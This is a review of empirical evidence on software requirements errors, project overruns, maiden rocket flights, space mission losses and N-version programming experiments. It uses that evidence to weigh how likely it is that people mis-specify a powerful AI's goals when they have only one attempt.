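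In another 31 reports, the software had met its requirements, but the testers had misunderstood them. One tester expected a unit to reject any commands it received while switched off, but the unit stored them and carried them out when it restarted. That behaviour was necessary and matched the specification. Critical reports from spacecraft in flight contained similar misunderstandings. Lutz and Mikulski's *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* describes a case in which "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover.

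Lutz and Mikulski recommend treating these false alarms as warnings, because behaviour that surprises testers may later surprise operators. Similarly, AI developers might approve a goal specification because they misunderstand what it would lead a system to do. They might discover the mistake by watching a weaker system follow the specification, but not by rereading it.

### Fifty-five accidents and near misses

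Other researchers start from failures and ask what kind of error caused them. Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, classified 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023. Two NASA teams had collected them over two years from sources including mission archives, accident reports and books. The teams included an incident if automation had behaved unexpectedly and someone could, with hindsight, have written the software differently. About 90% of the incidents were in aerospace, and the rest included well-known failures of medical devices and commercial systems. Seven of the 55 incidents killed people, and another 19 destroyed a vehicle or ended in the loss of a mission.

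In 47 of the 55 incidents (85%), the software produced wrong output. In the other eight, it stopped or responded far too slowly. A simple timer can detect that a computer has stopped responding, but detecting wrong output requires a person or another program that can work out what the output should be. Prokop judged that restarting the computer would have solved the problem in only four cases, just one of which involved wrong output.

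The teams also judged that adding code could have averted 22 of the incidents (40%). In one of these, crossing the International Date Line crashed the computers of F-22 fighters on their first overseas deployment, in 2007. Prokop classed only ten incidents (18%) as conventional programming errors, such as a mistyped value or two processes interfering with each other's timing. (The paper's abstract gives 16%, but its table and text give 18%.) None came from a programming language, a compiler or an operating system. Many of the remaining incidents involved incorrect stored data or a bad command from an operator.

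Nine incidents (16%) were "unknown-unknowns", which Prokop defines as situations that a project could not have discovered in advance with reasonable effort. Most involved highly unusual sensor readings or aerodynamics that engineers had studied but not fully understood. All nine are among the 22 incidents with missing code. In the other 13, the missing code would have handled situations that people could reasonably have anticipated, at least in the teams' judgement. That is mildly encouraging, because better methods might have prevented more than half of the omissions.

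These classifications rely heavily on hindsight. Once investigators know what went wrong, they can nearly always think of some code that would have prevented it. Prokop acknowledges this and hesitates to call every omission a requirements error. Preventing many of these incidents would take much more detailed requirements than people write in practice. It would be odd, for instance, to expect a written requirement that an aircraft's calculations allow for the date line, and a realistic test flight might be a better way to find the problem.

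A larger limitation is that the list leaves out all the missions on which the software worked, so its percentages are shares of failures and can't show how often software fails. The 22 incidents with missing code would imply a risk of 22% per mission if they had come from 100 missions, but only 0.22% if they had come from 10,000. Estimating odds from the shares requires a failure rate from another source. Even then, the shares would be biased if the teams were more likely to find good records of spectacular accidents than of dull ones.

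Earlier lists have the same problem but support a similar conclusion. The UK's Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving control systems and found that inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44%, according to the tutorial *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems*. The tutorial also quotes a much stronger claim by the company Safeware Engineering that almost all software-related accidents of the previous 20 years could be traced to flawed requirements. Both claims can be true if Safeware's counts any contributing flaw and the 44% figure counts only the main cause. The 44% figure is safer to use in the argument about AI, because nearly every large project has some flaw in its requirements that an investigator could later connect to an accident.

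Assigning a single cause can also hide the organisational problems behind an error. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson found that the accidents differed in detail but had very similar underlying factors, including complacency about software, unclear responsibility and poor flow of information. This agrees with Lutz's finding about communication between teams. If these factors explain most requirements errors, the error rate for a goal specification will depend a good deal on the organisation that writes it, and an average over past projects will be a poor guide to the rate for any particular project.

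### What companies report

Spacecraft are unusual products, but the *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* project (NaPiRE) surveys ordinary software companies about their problems with requirements. Its 2016 paper of the same name, by Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, analysed answers from 228 companies in ten countries, whose products ranged from car electronics to insurance systems. Each respondent chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21, then said which of them had been a major cause of project failure.

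| Problem | Companies that put it in their top five | Of these, companies that blamed it for project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 (39%) |
| Poor communication between the project team and the customer | 93 (41%) | 45 (48%) |
| Changing goals, business processes or requirements | 76 (33%) | 39 (51%) |
| Requirements too abstract to have one clear meaning | 76 (33%) | 28 (37%) |

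Incomplete requirements ranked first among problems overall and in the top three for small, medium and large companies. No single cause explained them. Respondents most often mentioned weak qualifications and a lack of experience among the people who worked on requirements, but each of these causes accounted for only about 9% of the answers.

The survey shows that missing requirements are a familiar complaint well beyond spacecraft software. It can't show that requirements cause more trouble than coding, because nearly everything on the list was a requirements problem. The answers are also opinions, usually from one person per company, and people who write software may prefer to blame the instructions they received.

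A requirement can also be right when someone writes it and wrong a year later because goals have changed. Respondents attributed such changes to new business needs and to customers who did not know what they wanted, among other causes. The usual remedy is to revise the software often. Yet among large companies that used agile methods, which are meant to make frequent revision easy, changing goals tied with incomplete requirements as the most common complaint, at 44% each. A goal specification for an AI that people could not later revise would have this problem in an extreme form, because even a perfect account of what people want now might not suit them later.

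### Does a late correction cost more?

Software engineers have long taught that requirements errors are especially expensive to correct late. *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems* quotes the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who wrote in 1987 that no part of building software is harder to fix later than deciding what to build. The usual explanation is that changing one sentence in a specification can require changing hundreds of lines of code, along with the tests and manuals that depend on them. If so, developers may find a mistake in a specification well before a critical try and still be reluctant to correct it.

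The best-known figures come from Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which drew on large projects of the 1970s at IBM, the aerospace company TRW and elsewhere. One widely copied chart shows the cost of correcting a requirements error rising about 40-fold by acceptance testing, when users try the finished product. Another shows a 100-fold rise for large projects before delivery. The effect is still widely believed. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2021), a post on the blog It Will Never Work in Theory, checked four undergraduate textbooks and found that all of them taught that the cost rises exponentially.

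Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, reviewed the evidence that issues become harder to resolve the longer they are left, and found surprisingly little. Nearly every citation they followed led to Boehm's book or his related work, and the underlying data were often no longer available. A 2004 NASA report listed nine studies of the effect, but only Boehm's book used data from real projects. Several of the others used invented examples.

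They then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, using logs that recorded developers' working time by the minute and the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed. The median time to find, repair and check a requirements error was 13 minutes during a requirements review and 24 minutes during system testing. The slowest tenth of corrections took at least 42 minutes during review and at least 126 during system testing. Neither increase was statistically significant. Across all combinations of phases, the only significant increase was a threefold rise for errors introduced in planning and removed during unit testing.

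These results rule out a universal law of 100-fold increases, and Menzies and colleagues claim no more than that. Their projects were small. The median project had a team of six, lasted 61 days and produced about 4,200 lines of code. All of them used the Team Software Process, which relies on careful planning and frequent reviews. Two of the paper's four authors worked for the organization that had developed this method. The newsletter Computer Things also objects that every project used such a heavyweight process. Developers in the sample removed 44% of defects before coding began, somewhat below the 52% that the consultants Capers Jones and Olivier Bonsignour report for large projects that strongly emphasize early removal.

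The study's measure of time may also hide errors that took a long time to fix. It divided the time for a whole review or test session by the number of defects handled, so a session with one very difficult correction and many easy ones could still have a low average. The analysis did not account for severity, and about a quarter of the defects were in documentation. The data also ended at delivery, and the traditional claim is strongest after that point. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies found steep increases even before delivery, so some sign of them should have appeared in this data.

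More recent figures still show that the cost of fixing an error increases at later stages. *Programming During RE* (Berry, 2022) collects several sets of estimates, each relative to the cost at the earliest stage. By the latest stage, the cost is 6.7 times as high in a set from 2016 and about 25 times as high in one from 2017. Three methods in a 2010 NASA study gave estimates ranging from 21 to 186 times, so the estimates varied widely even within a single organisation.

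Size probably explains part of the disagreement. Boehm's own data showed a flatter curve for small projects, and engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported ratios of more than 100 for large ones, although they did not publish the data. But size can't be the whole explanation, because on a missile defence system with a million lines of code, design changes took only about twice the effort of changes made during coding and testing. Boehm thought this was because the developers had dealt with the riskiest decisions about the system's structure early.

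For the argument about AI, the dispute is mostly relevant to the period before a critical try, because correction might be impossible afterwards. The results of Menzies and colleagues give some reason to think that developers could keep corrections easy by revising and testing a goal specification in small steps. The older figures suggest that corrections could become harder if a large system came to depend on a mistaken specification before anyone noticed the mistake.

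These costs apply only to errors that someone has found, and finding them early can be expensive or impossible. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, a post from an association of programmers, notes that some people won't read a requirements document but will try working software, and that some coding mistakes appear only when developers put the parts together. The missing requirements on the seven spacecraft became apparent even later, when debris drifted past a sensor or a solar panel failed to open. To correct those cheaply at the start, a reviewer would have had to imagine the event first.

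## Failure rates of large projects and one-attempt missions

Prokop's list of incidents doesn't give a failure rate, which requires a count of every attempt, including the successes. Researchers have made such counts for software projects and for rockets and spacecraft. Rockets and spacecraft are more useful for the argument about AI because their builders usually can't bring them back for repair.

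### Software projects

The most widely quoted failure rate for software comes from the Standish Group, an American research firm. Its 1994 *Chaos* report classed 16% of software projects as successful, 53% as "challenged" and 31% as failed. A successful project finished on time, within budget and with every feature originally planned. A challenged project delivered a working product but missed at least one of those targets, and a failed project was cancelled. Used as a base rate, these figures would give a new project about a one in six chance of meeting all three targets.

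Robert Glass, a software engineer, argued in a column for Communications of the ACM that the figures don't deserve this trust. Most academic studies had reached different results, and Standish had refused to tell researchers where its data came from. Two researchers then found that the original report described contacting a random sample of executives and "asking them to share failure stories". A high failure rate among projects collected this way says very little about projects in general, though Glass admitted that nobody outside Standish knew how much of its data came from this request. He recalled that people in the 1980s had cited a US government study in the same way, until someone reread it and found that it covered only projects already known to be failing.

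*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) argues that the Chaos Report's definitions of project success and failure are themselves flawed. They measure only how well someone forecast a project's cost, duration and features, and they penalise errors in just one direction. A manager who doubles every estimate will usually finish under budget and appear successful, while a manager whose estimates are right on average will often appear to fail. Eveleens and Verhoef applied the definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects and found that the results did not reflect what had happened. Averaging such figures across companies makes them even less meaningful, because each company's forecasts have their own unknown bias.

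*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects that firms and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014, and compares actual with estimated cost for 4,677 of them. The median project cost about as much as budgeted, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, because a few went far over budget. The worst was a customisation job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

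Large overruns in this sample follow a power law, which means that extreme cases are much more common than under a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve). Among projects that cost more than double their estimate, the share that cost more than *x* times the estimate is roughly

(*x*/2)^−1.3.

By this formula, about 40% of those projects cost more than four times their estimate and about 5% cost more than twenty times. A manager who assumed a normal distribution would consider a twentyfold overrun practically impossible. The fitted curve has no finite variance, so the spread among a manager's past projects is a poor guide to how badly the next one could go. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the power law arises because a problem in one component sets off problems in others that depend on it. They produced a power law this way in a computer simulation, which shows that the explanation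 is possible but not that it is correct.

Real overruns are probably worse than these figures. Only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to share data, and firms that track their costs carefully may also control them better. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects, so it is probably biased towards success. Standish's survey had the opposite bias because it asked for stories of failure.

None of these surveys measured whether the software was correct, so they are only weak evidence about the chance of specifying a goal correctly. The incubator thermostat without a status indicator could have been finished early and under budget. An excellent program can also arrive three years late, and an overrun can even be a good sign if it happened because people found a mistake and corrected it before delivery.

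### Maiden flights of rockets

A rocket launch is closer to a critical try, because nobody can stop a rocket in mid-air and repair it. Four sources report how often new rockets fail on their first flights: The Space Review's *First flight facts* (2006), an earlier article in the same publication, Seradata's *Analysis and Data*, and Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025).

| Source | Rockets counted | Maiden flights | Failures | Failure rate |
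|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Review, earlier article | Each rocket family from Sputnik's onwards, to 2006 | 48 | 21, plus 2 partial | 44% |
| The Space Review, *First flight facts* | New rockets, 1980 to March 2002 | 29 | 14 | 48% |
| Seradata | Brand-new rockets, 2000 to about 2013 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Slingshot | New rockets, 2010 to March 2025 | 40 | 18 | 45% |

Slingshot's later and larger count shows no lasting improvement in the reliability of new rockets, although Seradata thought its own low figure might be a sign of one. Jacklin (2019), in *Small-Satellite Mission Failure Rates*, puts the average failure rate for all launches from 1975 to 2017 at 6.1%, so a maiden flight is about seven times as likely to fail as an average launch. In 1958, 21 of 28 launches failed. Rocket builders improved quickly in the years that followed, but Jacklin found little progress after the mid-1970s.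 One possible reason is that builders have to start learning again with each new rocket. More recently, Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* counted eight failures in 259 attempts, or about 3%.

The builder's experience makes a large difference. In the count for 1980 to 2002, experienced companies lost 33% of their maiden flights and newcomers lost 73%. Experience with a similar rocket seems to help even more. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) covers the first two flights of new American rockets by builders with at least five earlier successful launches. It counts an existing model with a significant change, such as a different engine, as a new rocket. Only 15 of the 151 flights failed, or about 10%.

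The right base rate for a very powerful AI therefore depends on how new the system would be. AI companies have trained many models, so they are more like experienced rocket builders than newcomers. If a powerful AI is a modified version of a model they already understand, 10% is the more natural starting point. If its greater ability changes how it behaves, it is more like a new rocket, for which experienced builders have a 33% failure rate. Both rates count missions lost for any reason, including a burst pipe, so neither estimates the chance that a goal specification is wrong.

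Engineers have also tended to underestimate the risk of early flights. Their usual method, probabilistic risk assessment, adds up the ways known parts can fail. Cross and Vesely say that this typically describes a mature rocket, after testing and flights have removed many of the early problems. It misses or underestimates design errors, installation mistakes and faults that appear only when all the parts operate together. The average rocket can be ten times as likely to fail on its first flight as on a flight at maturity. A safety estimate for a new AI could be too optimistic for the same reason if it included only the problems that developers had already seen in earlier systems.

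The 45% figure may also be too high for a true single attempt, because many companies use a maiden flight as a test and plan to fly again whatever happens. Such a company may reasonably skip an expensive ground test that it would insist on if it had only one rocket. After the German company Isar Aerospace's Spectrum rocket fell into the sea in March 2025, its chief executive called the flight of about 30 seconds "a great success". Of the 18 rockets in Slingshot's table that failed on their maiden flights, 13 had flown again by then, and at least eight of those succeeded on the second attempt. Only one rocket in 18 failed on its third flight, although this is partly because some makers had already given up on their rockets.

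Counts of failed maiden flights also depend on the definition of failure. Slingshot counts the first Ariane 6 flight, in July 2024, as a failure, although the rocket released satellites into orbit before its upper stage malfunctioned. In 2025 the American rocket New Glenn and the Chinese rockets Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A all reached orbit on their maiden flights but lost the boosters their makers had hoped to land. *12 times rockets and spacecraft crashed and burned in 2025* (2025) includes all three, but acknowledges that this isn't entirely fair because landing was a secondary objective. The failure of the Australian rocket Eris on its maiden flight in July 2025 was less ambiguous. Todd (2025) attributed it to "the curse of maiden flights".

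### Missions to Mars and the Moon

Planetary missions have a poor record, but most of the failures came early or from one country. *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* (2021) counts 31 successes and 35 failures among 66 spacecraft. The Soviet Union had 25 of the failures and the United States had six. Half of the 26 orbiters succeeded, but only five of the 16 landers did. Rovers also have to land, but four of the six attempts succeeded.

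According to an article in The Space Review, which counts missions rather than individual spacecraft, NASA succeeded with nine of its first 15 missions to Mars, through the Mars Odyssey orbiter in 2001. Fourteen of the 19 Soviet and Russian missions failed, and only one was a complete success. Many of the 1960s probes never left Earth's vicinity because their rockets failed, so these losses are little evidence of whether the probes themselves would have worked.

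The record has since improved greatly. Astronomy's *Mars missions* (2016) reports that fewer than half of 42 missions reached their objective and returned significant data, but that all six missions of the 2000s lasted longer than expected. One of the six, Europe's Mars Express orbiter, released a small lander, Beagle 2, that never made contact. NASA launched nine missions to Mars from 2001 to 2020, and all nine achieved their main objectives. Nine successes in a row are strong evidence of progress, but a true failure rate of 28% would still produce such a run about one time in twenty.

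Moon missions have also improved since the 1950s, when 84.6% failed fully or partly, according to a count in The Hindu. But about half of all attempts to land still fail, according to Jatan.Space's *We’re building future technologies for the Moon without closing missed milestones*. As with rockets, knowledge from other people's attempts gives a newcomer only limited help.

### First small satellites

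Small satellites provide a larger sample of first attempts by beginners. Many come from universities, and *Reliving 24 Years in the Next 12 Minutes* (Swartwout, 2018) reports that 95 of the 168 schools that had flown a satellite had flown only one. Of the 344 university satellites launched from 1994 to 2017, about 40% achieved none of their main objectives, even though most of these reached orbit. Excluding launch failures, the rate approaches 50%.

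Swartwout also compared different kinds of builders. Universities that their governments had designated as national centres for spacecraft engineering had a failure rate of 25%, while other schools that had launched only a few satellites failed 65% of the time. Schools without government backing that kept building satellites improved over the years and began to overtake the national centres. Swartwout told Smithsonian Magazine that a builder's first small satellite has about an even chance of success, which rises to between 75% and 80% for later ones. Venturini (2017), in *Improving Mission Success of CubeSats*, found a similar gap between universities, with a success rate of 45%, and industry, with 77%. (CubeSats are small satellites that builders assemble from standard units 10 centimetres wide.)

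Swartwout blames many of the student failures on a lack of tests of the complete satellite. A small satellite usually travels on someone else's rocket, so the students can't delay the launch when they have trouble putting the satellite together. The easiest way to catch up is to drop the final tests. One would want thorough testing before a single attempt, and AI developers could also come under pressure from a deadline they don't control.

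Small satellites of all kinds failed more often as they became more popular. Jacklin found that 28.6% of missions failed wholly or partly from 2000 to 2008, compared with 42.6% from 2009 to 2016, when companies and universities launched about three times as many each year. Launch failures stayed at around 6%, so they do not explain the increase. An influx of beginners might explain it, although Jacklin's figures do not separate first satellites from later ones. Foust, a space journalist, reported that reliability had risen again by 2018, perhaps partly because one company, Planet, had built hundreds of satellites to much the same design.

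### How much of the failure rate is due to software

All of these rates include hardware failures, which are largely irrelevant to whether people can specify a goal correctly. Cross and Vesely classified the 15 failures in their sample by the part of the rocket responsible. Engines and solid motors caused six, and the separation of stages or of the protective nose cone caused another six. The mechanism that steers the engines caused one. Only two came from avionics, the electronics and software that control the flight.

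Two avionics failures in 151 flights is a rate of 1.3%. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 5%. The figure covers hardware as well as software, so software alone may have caused fewer losses. Experienced companies ran the flights and often reused code from earlier models. Even so, this is one of the most encouraging figures for anyone who doubts the argument about AI, because the programs on these rockets almost certainly contained defects, yet these very rarely caused the loss of a mission.

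Software causes a larger share of losses when a spacecraft must make decisions by itself. NASA sent seven missions to Mars after the Viking landers of the 1970s and up to 2001, and four of them failed. An error in navigation software caused the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter. The landing software of Mars Polar Lander probably registered the jolt of its unfolding legs as contact with the ground and shut down the engines too early. A propulsion fault probably destroyed Mars Observer, and nobody knows why NASA lost contact with the two small Deep Space 2 probes.

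Three of the lunar landers in Prokop's list crashed on their builders' first landing attempts: Israel's Beresheet and India's Vikram in 2019, and Hakuto-R, built by the Japanese company ispace, in 2023. As Hakuto-R passed over a crater rim, its measured altitude jumped by about three kilometres. The reading was correct, but the software was programmed to disregard a sensor whose readings differed too much from the expected values. The software then estimated that the lander was close to the surface, although it was still about five kilometres up, and the lander hovered until its fuel ran out. The company had changed the landing site late in development, and its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new approach. Engineers had added a safety check of the kind Lutz recommends, but it was wrong for the new conditions.

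Foust reports that communications and power systems are the leading known causes of small satellite failures, but nearly a quarter of failures have no known cause. An article in The Space Review says that almost 30% of university satellites that reached orbit between 2000 and 2015 were dead on arrival, and a satellite that never transmits leaves almost no evidence of what went wrong. Software could have caused some of these failures, so the shares that investigators attribute to each cause are incomplete.

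### Four missions that failed

Yudkowsky uses lost space probes to illustrate the danger of having only one attempt. Investigations into such losses also help identify which tests might have prevented them, and the answer varies a good deal between cases.

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke apart about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996, destroying four scientific satellites. Its engineers had reused software from the successful Ariane 4 in the unit that measured the rocket's position and motion. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold values above 32,767. The number had always stayed within that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same program and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier because of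 the same error, known as a common-cause error. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and steered the rocket sharply off course.

The routine had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The engineers had kept it running because Ariane 4 had needed it briefly if a countdown stopped at the last moment. They had protected four of seven similar conversions against overflow but left three unprotected to save computing time, believing the values could never grow too large. The official inquiry found that the unit's requirements did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory and that nobody had tested the unit with it, although such a test was feasible. Prokop classes the loss as a conventional programming error, but it was just as much a requirements error. The code met Ariane 4's requirements, and its years of successful use there gave false reassurance about Ariane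 5.

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter came much too close to Mars in September 1999 and probably burned up in the atmosphere. Astronomy's *NASA's failures* gives the mission's cost as $327 million. A program on the ground calculated the effect of small thruster firings in pound-force seconds, while the navigators' software expected newton-seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated each push by that factor. The errors accumulated over the nine-month journey, and the probe passed about 57 kilometres above the surface instead of the planned 226.

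The specification had correctly called for metric units, and ordinary verification would have caught the error. The navigators had months to react and had noticed that some of their figures disagreed, but the project never traced the discrepancy to its source. The loss is therefore evidence that an organisation can miss a simple error despite a correct specification, time and warning signs, and only weak evidence that specifying the right thing is difficult.

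NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer orbiter on 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to reach Mars. Controllers had turned off its transmitter, as planned, while the probe pressurised its fuel tanks, and they never heard from it again. Investigators had no data from those minutes, so they could only infer the most probable cause. They concluded that small amounts of oxidiser had leaked past valves during the 11-month journey, collected in cold tubing, and reacted with fuel there during pressurisation, bursting the tubing.

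The design came from satellites in Earth orbit, which pressurise their tanks soon after launch, so a slow leak had never had time to matter. No short test on the ground could have reproduced 11 months of leakage in the cold of space. Engineers might still have foreseen the problem by asking how the new mission differed from the old ones, and the investigators criticised the project for relying too heavily on equipment designed for other conditions. The loss of Mars Observer is relevant to AI because the dangerous condition arose only on the real mission, and many alignment researchers fear the same will be true of a powerful AI. The fault was in hardware, however, so the case is not evidence of how often software fails.

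Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976. NASA expected the mission to last 90 days, but the lander worked for more than six years. In November 1982, controllers sent new software to improve the charging of its ageing batteries. The update overwrote data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, which ended contact. Controllers could have corrected almost any other mistake with another update, but without contact they could not send one.

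People therefore do not get unlimited attempts even with a system they can correct, because any correction might prevent the next one. Good design can reduce this danger. In July 2023 controllers accidentally commanded Voyager 2 to turn its antenna slightly away from the Earth. They restored contact about two weeks later with an especially powerful signal, and if that had failed, the probe would have realigned itself in October without a new command. The equivalent for an AI would be a way to shut it down or retrain it that still worked after a bad update to its goals.

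### Missions that worked the first time

Lists of famous failures or successes can mislead, but successful missions still show what engineers do when they know they can't try again. The first Space Shuttle flight, in April 1981, carried two astronauts. Before the first launch attempt, the Shuttle's computers failed to synchronise because of a defect that years of testing had not eliminated. Controllers could still stop the launch at that point, so they called it off, and the Shuttle flew successfully two days later.

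NASA's James Webb Space Telescope, which launched in December 2021, had to unfold itself too far away for any crew to repair it. Engineers had identified 344 single points of failure, where one fault could ruin all or much of the mission. Everything worked, although with so many ways to fail, the project had looked likely to fail by default. Practice runs had torn the delicate sunshield and a test with loud noise had shaken fasteners loose from its cover, but engineers repaired both problems on the ground. Webb launched more than a decade late and cost about $10 billion, many times its earliest estimates. The Standish Group would have called it "challenged", even though much of the delay came from finding and correcting mistakes.

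Some missions can't be rehearsed in full. In 2012 NASA lowered the rover Curiosity to the surface of Mars on cables from a hovering platform, which nobody had done before. Engineers couldn't rehearse the whole landing on Earth because its gravity is stronger and its atmosphere thicker. Instead, they tested the parachute in a wind tunnel and the landing radar on aircraft, then used simulations to study how the parts would work together. The landing succeeded on the first attempt. This approach depended on a good theory of how the parts would interact on Mars. It can fail when a simulation leaves out important terrain, as happened with the Hakuto-R crash.

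Parker Solar Probe, which NASA launched in August 2018, has flown far closer to the Sun than any earlier spacecraft. Its carbon heat shield was designed to withstand about 1,400 °C while the instruments behind it stayed near room temperature. Before launch, engineers spent about two months testing the assembled spacecraft in a vacuum chamber that reproduced the extreme temperatures of space. To test a sensor that the shield would not protect, they used modified cinema projectors and a French furnace that concentrates sunlight with thousands of mirrors. The probe also needed software that could keep the shield pointed at the Sun on its own, because radio instructions from Earth would take too long to arrive.

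The mission's path reduced the risk further. An earlier design would have used nuclear power and Jupiter's gravity to make only a couple of passes, even closer to the Sun. NASA replaced it with a cheaper solar-powered mission that approached in stages by repeatedly flying past Venus. Parker's first pass, in November 2018, came within about 24 million kilometres of the Sun's surface, compared with the previous record of about 43 million. On 24 December 2024, the probe came within 6.1 million kilometres while out of contact, so nobody could have intervened. By then it had survived 21 less extreme passes, and after each one engineers could check the shield and the software before letting it go closer.

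## Experiments in which many people implement one specification

Each space mission has a different task, so a count of losses doesn't show whether the problems were hard or the teams careless. Researchers can hold the task fixed by giving many programmers the same specification, keeping them apart and running their programs on the same inputs. Differences between the programs then show how much the specification left open. If the programs fail on the same inputs more often than chance would explain, the programmers' mistakes are not independent.

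Whether careful checking can make up for having only one attempt depends partly on whether the checkers make independent mistakes. Karnofsky imagined 100 expert checkers. If each had an even chance of missing a fatal defect, independently of the others, at least one would almost certainly find it. But 100 checkers who all shared one misunderstanding would be little better than one.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

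Engineers fit spare parts to guard against hardware failure because identical parts rarely wear out at the same moment. A copy of a program has the same mistakes as the original, so the backup unit on Ariane 5 did not help. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore write several versions of a program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

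Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but not each other. They sent questions by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. Knight and Leveson had already rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment.

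Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was admitted, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests. Each input required 241 results, and a program failed on an input if any result was wrong.

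Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, about 1% of the total. Most programs did better than their programmers had predicted.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson took each program's share of failed tests as its probability of failure, *p*. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

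*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

The probability that exactly one program fails, *P*₁, is the sum of the 27 programs' probabilities of being the only one to fail. The probability that two or more fail together is *P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. The expected number of joint failures over a million inputs is about 127, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on Derek Jones's blog, Shape of Code, but Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

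They measured the gap with the statistic

*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*)),

where *K* is the observed number of joint failures and *n* is the number of tests. It expresses the gap in standard deviations, and here one standard deviation is about 11 joint failures. Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and the result was 100.51. Jones points out that the formula is a poor approximation for very rare events, but with a gap this large it makes no difference.

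Bad habits learned from the same teachers don't fully explain the shared failures. One program written in Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program written in Irvine, California, failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which appeared in two or more programs. One of these shared faults involved three points in a straight line. A program can check for this by calculating the angle at one of the points, which is 180° if that point lies between the others and 0° if it lies at one end. At least two students handled only one of these two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision the program had to use.

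The four programs with the cosine mistake failed together on only eight inputs, so a shared mistake does not always cause shared failures. Conversely, faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same difficult input. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines the faults of the 27 programs in more detail and offers a model of how this happens.

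Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity or gap in the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble. They also suggested that compilers and tests may catch a programmer's individual slips more easily than misconceptions that many programmers share. If the second suggestion is right, a critical try is riskier, because reviewers of a goal specification would remove each other's slips and leave mostly the errors that all of them were inclined to make.

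### The dispute over the result

The result annoyed the main advocates of N-version programming: the computer scientist Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped invent the method in the 1970s, and his former students. After nearly five years of criticism, Knight and Leveson (1990) answered the objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said that their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had used a more rigorous process and found hardly any shared faults. In a project with six versions of a flight-control program, the team removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had measured whether the six versions *failed* together, which is what matters when a system chooses its output by a vote among the versions. They also pointed out that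 testers found five faults after acceptance, and one pair of those was identical. Five faults is a tiny sample, but it fits the idea that shared faults survive testing.

Avižienis considered the Virginia and Irvine problem too small to allow much diversity, because its specification ran to six pages and UCLA's to 64. Knight and Leveson thought the UCLA specification allowed less diversity than theirs. It was long because it dictated algorithms and intermediate results, so the six versions had much the same design. Knight and Leveson's specification stated only what the program should do.

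Another complaint was that 200 tests were too few. But the students had also tested their programs themselves, and the 200 tests were used only to select programs for the experiment. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, far less often than the programs in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates.

The best answer to the critics is that other researchers got the same result. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

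In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a majority vote among three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, roughly a seventeenth of the average for a single program, and they never concluded that voting was useless. But if programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of about 40.

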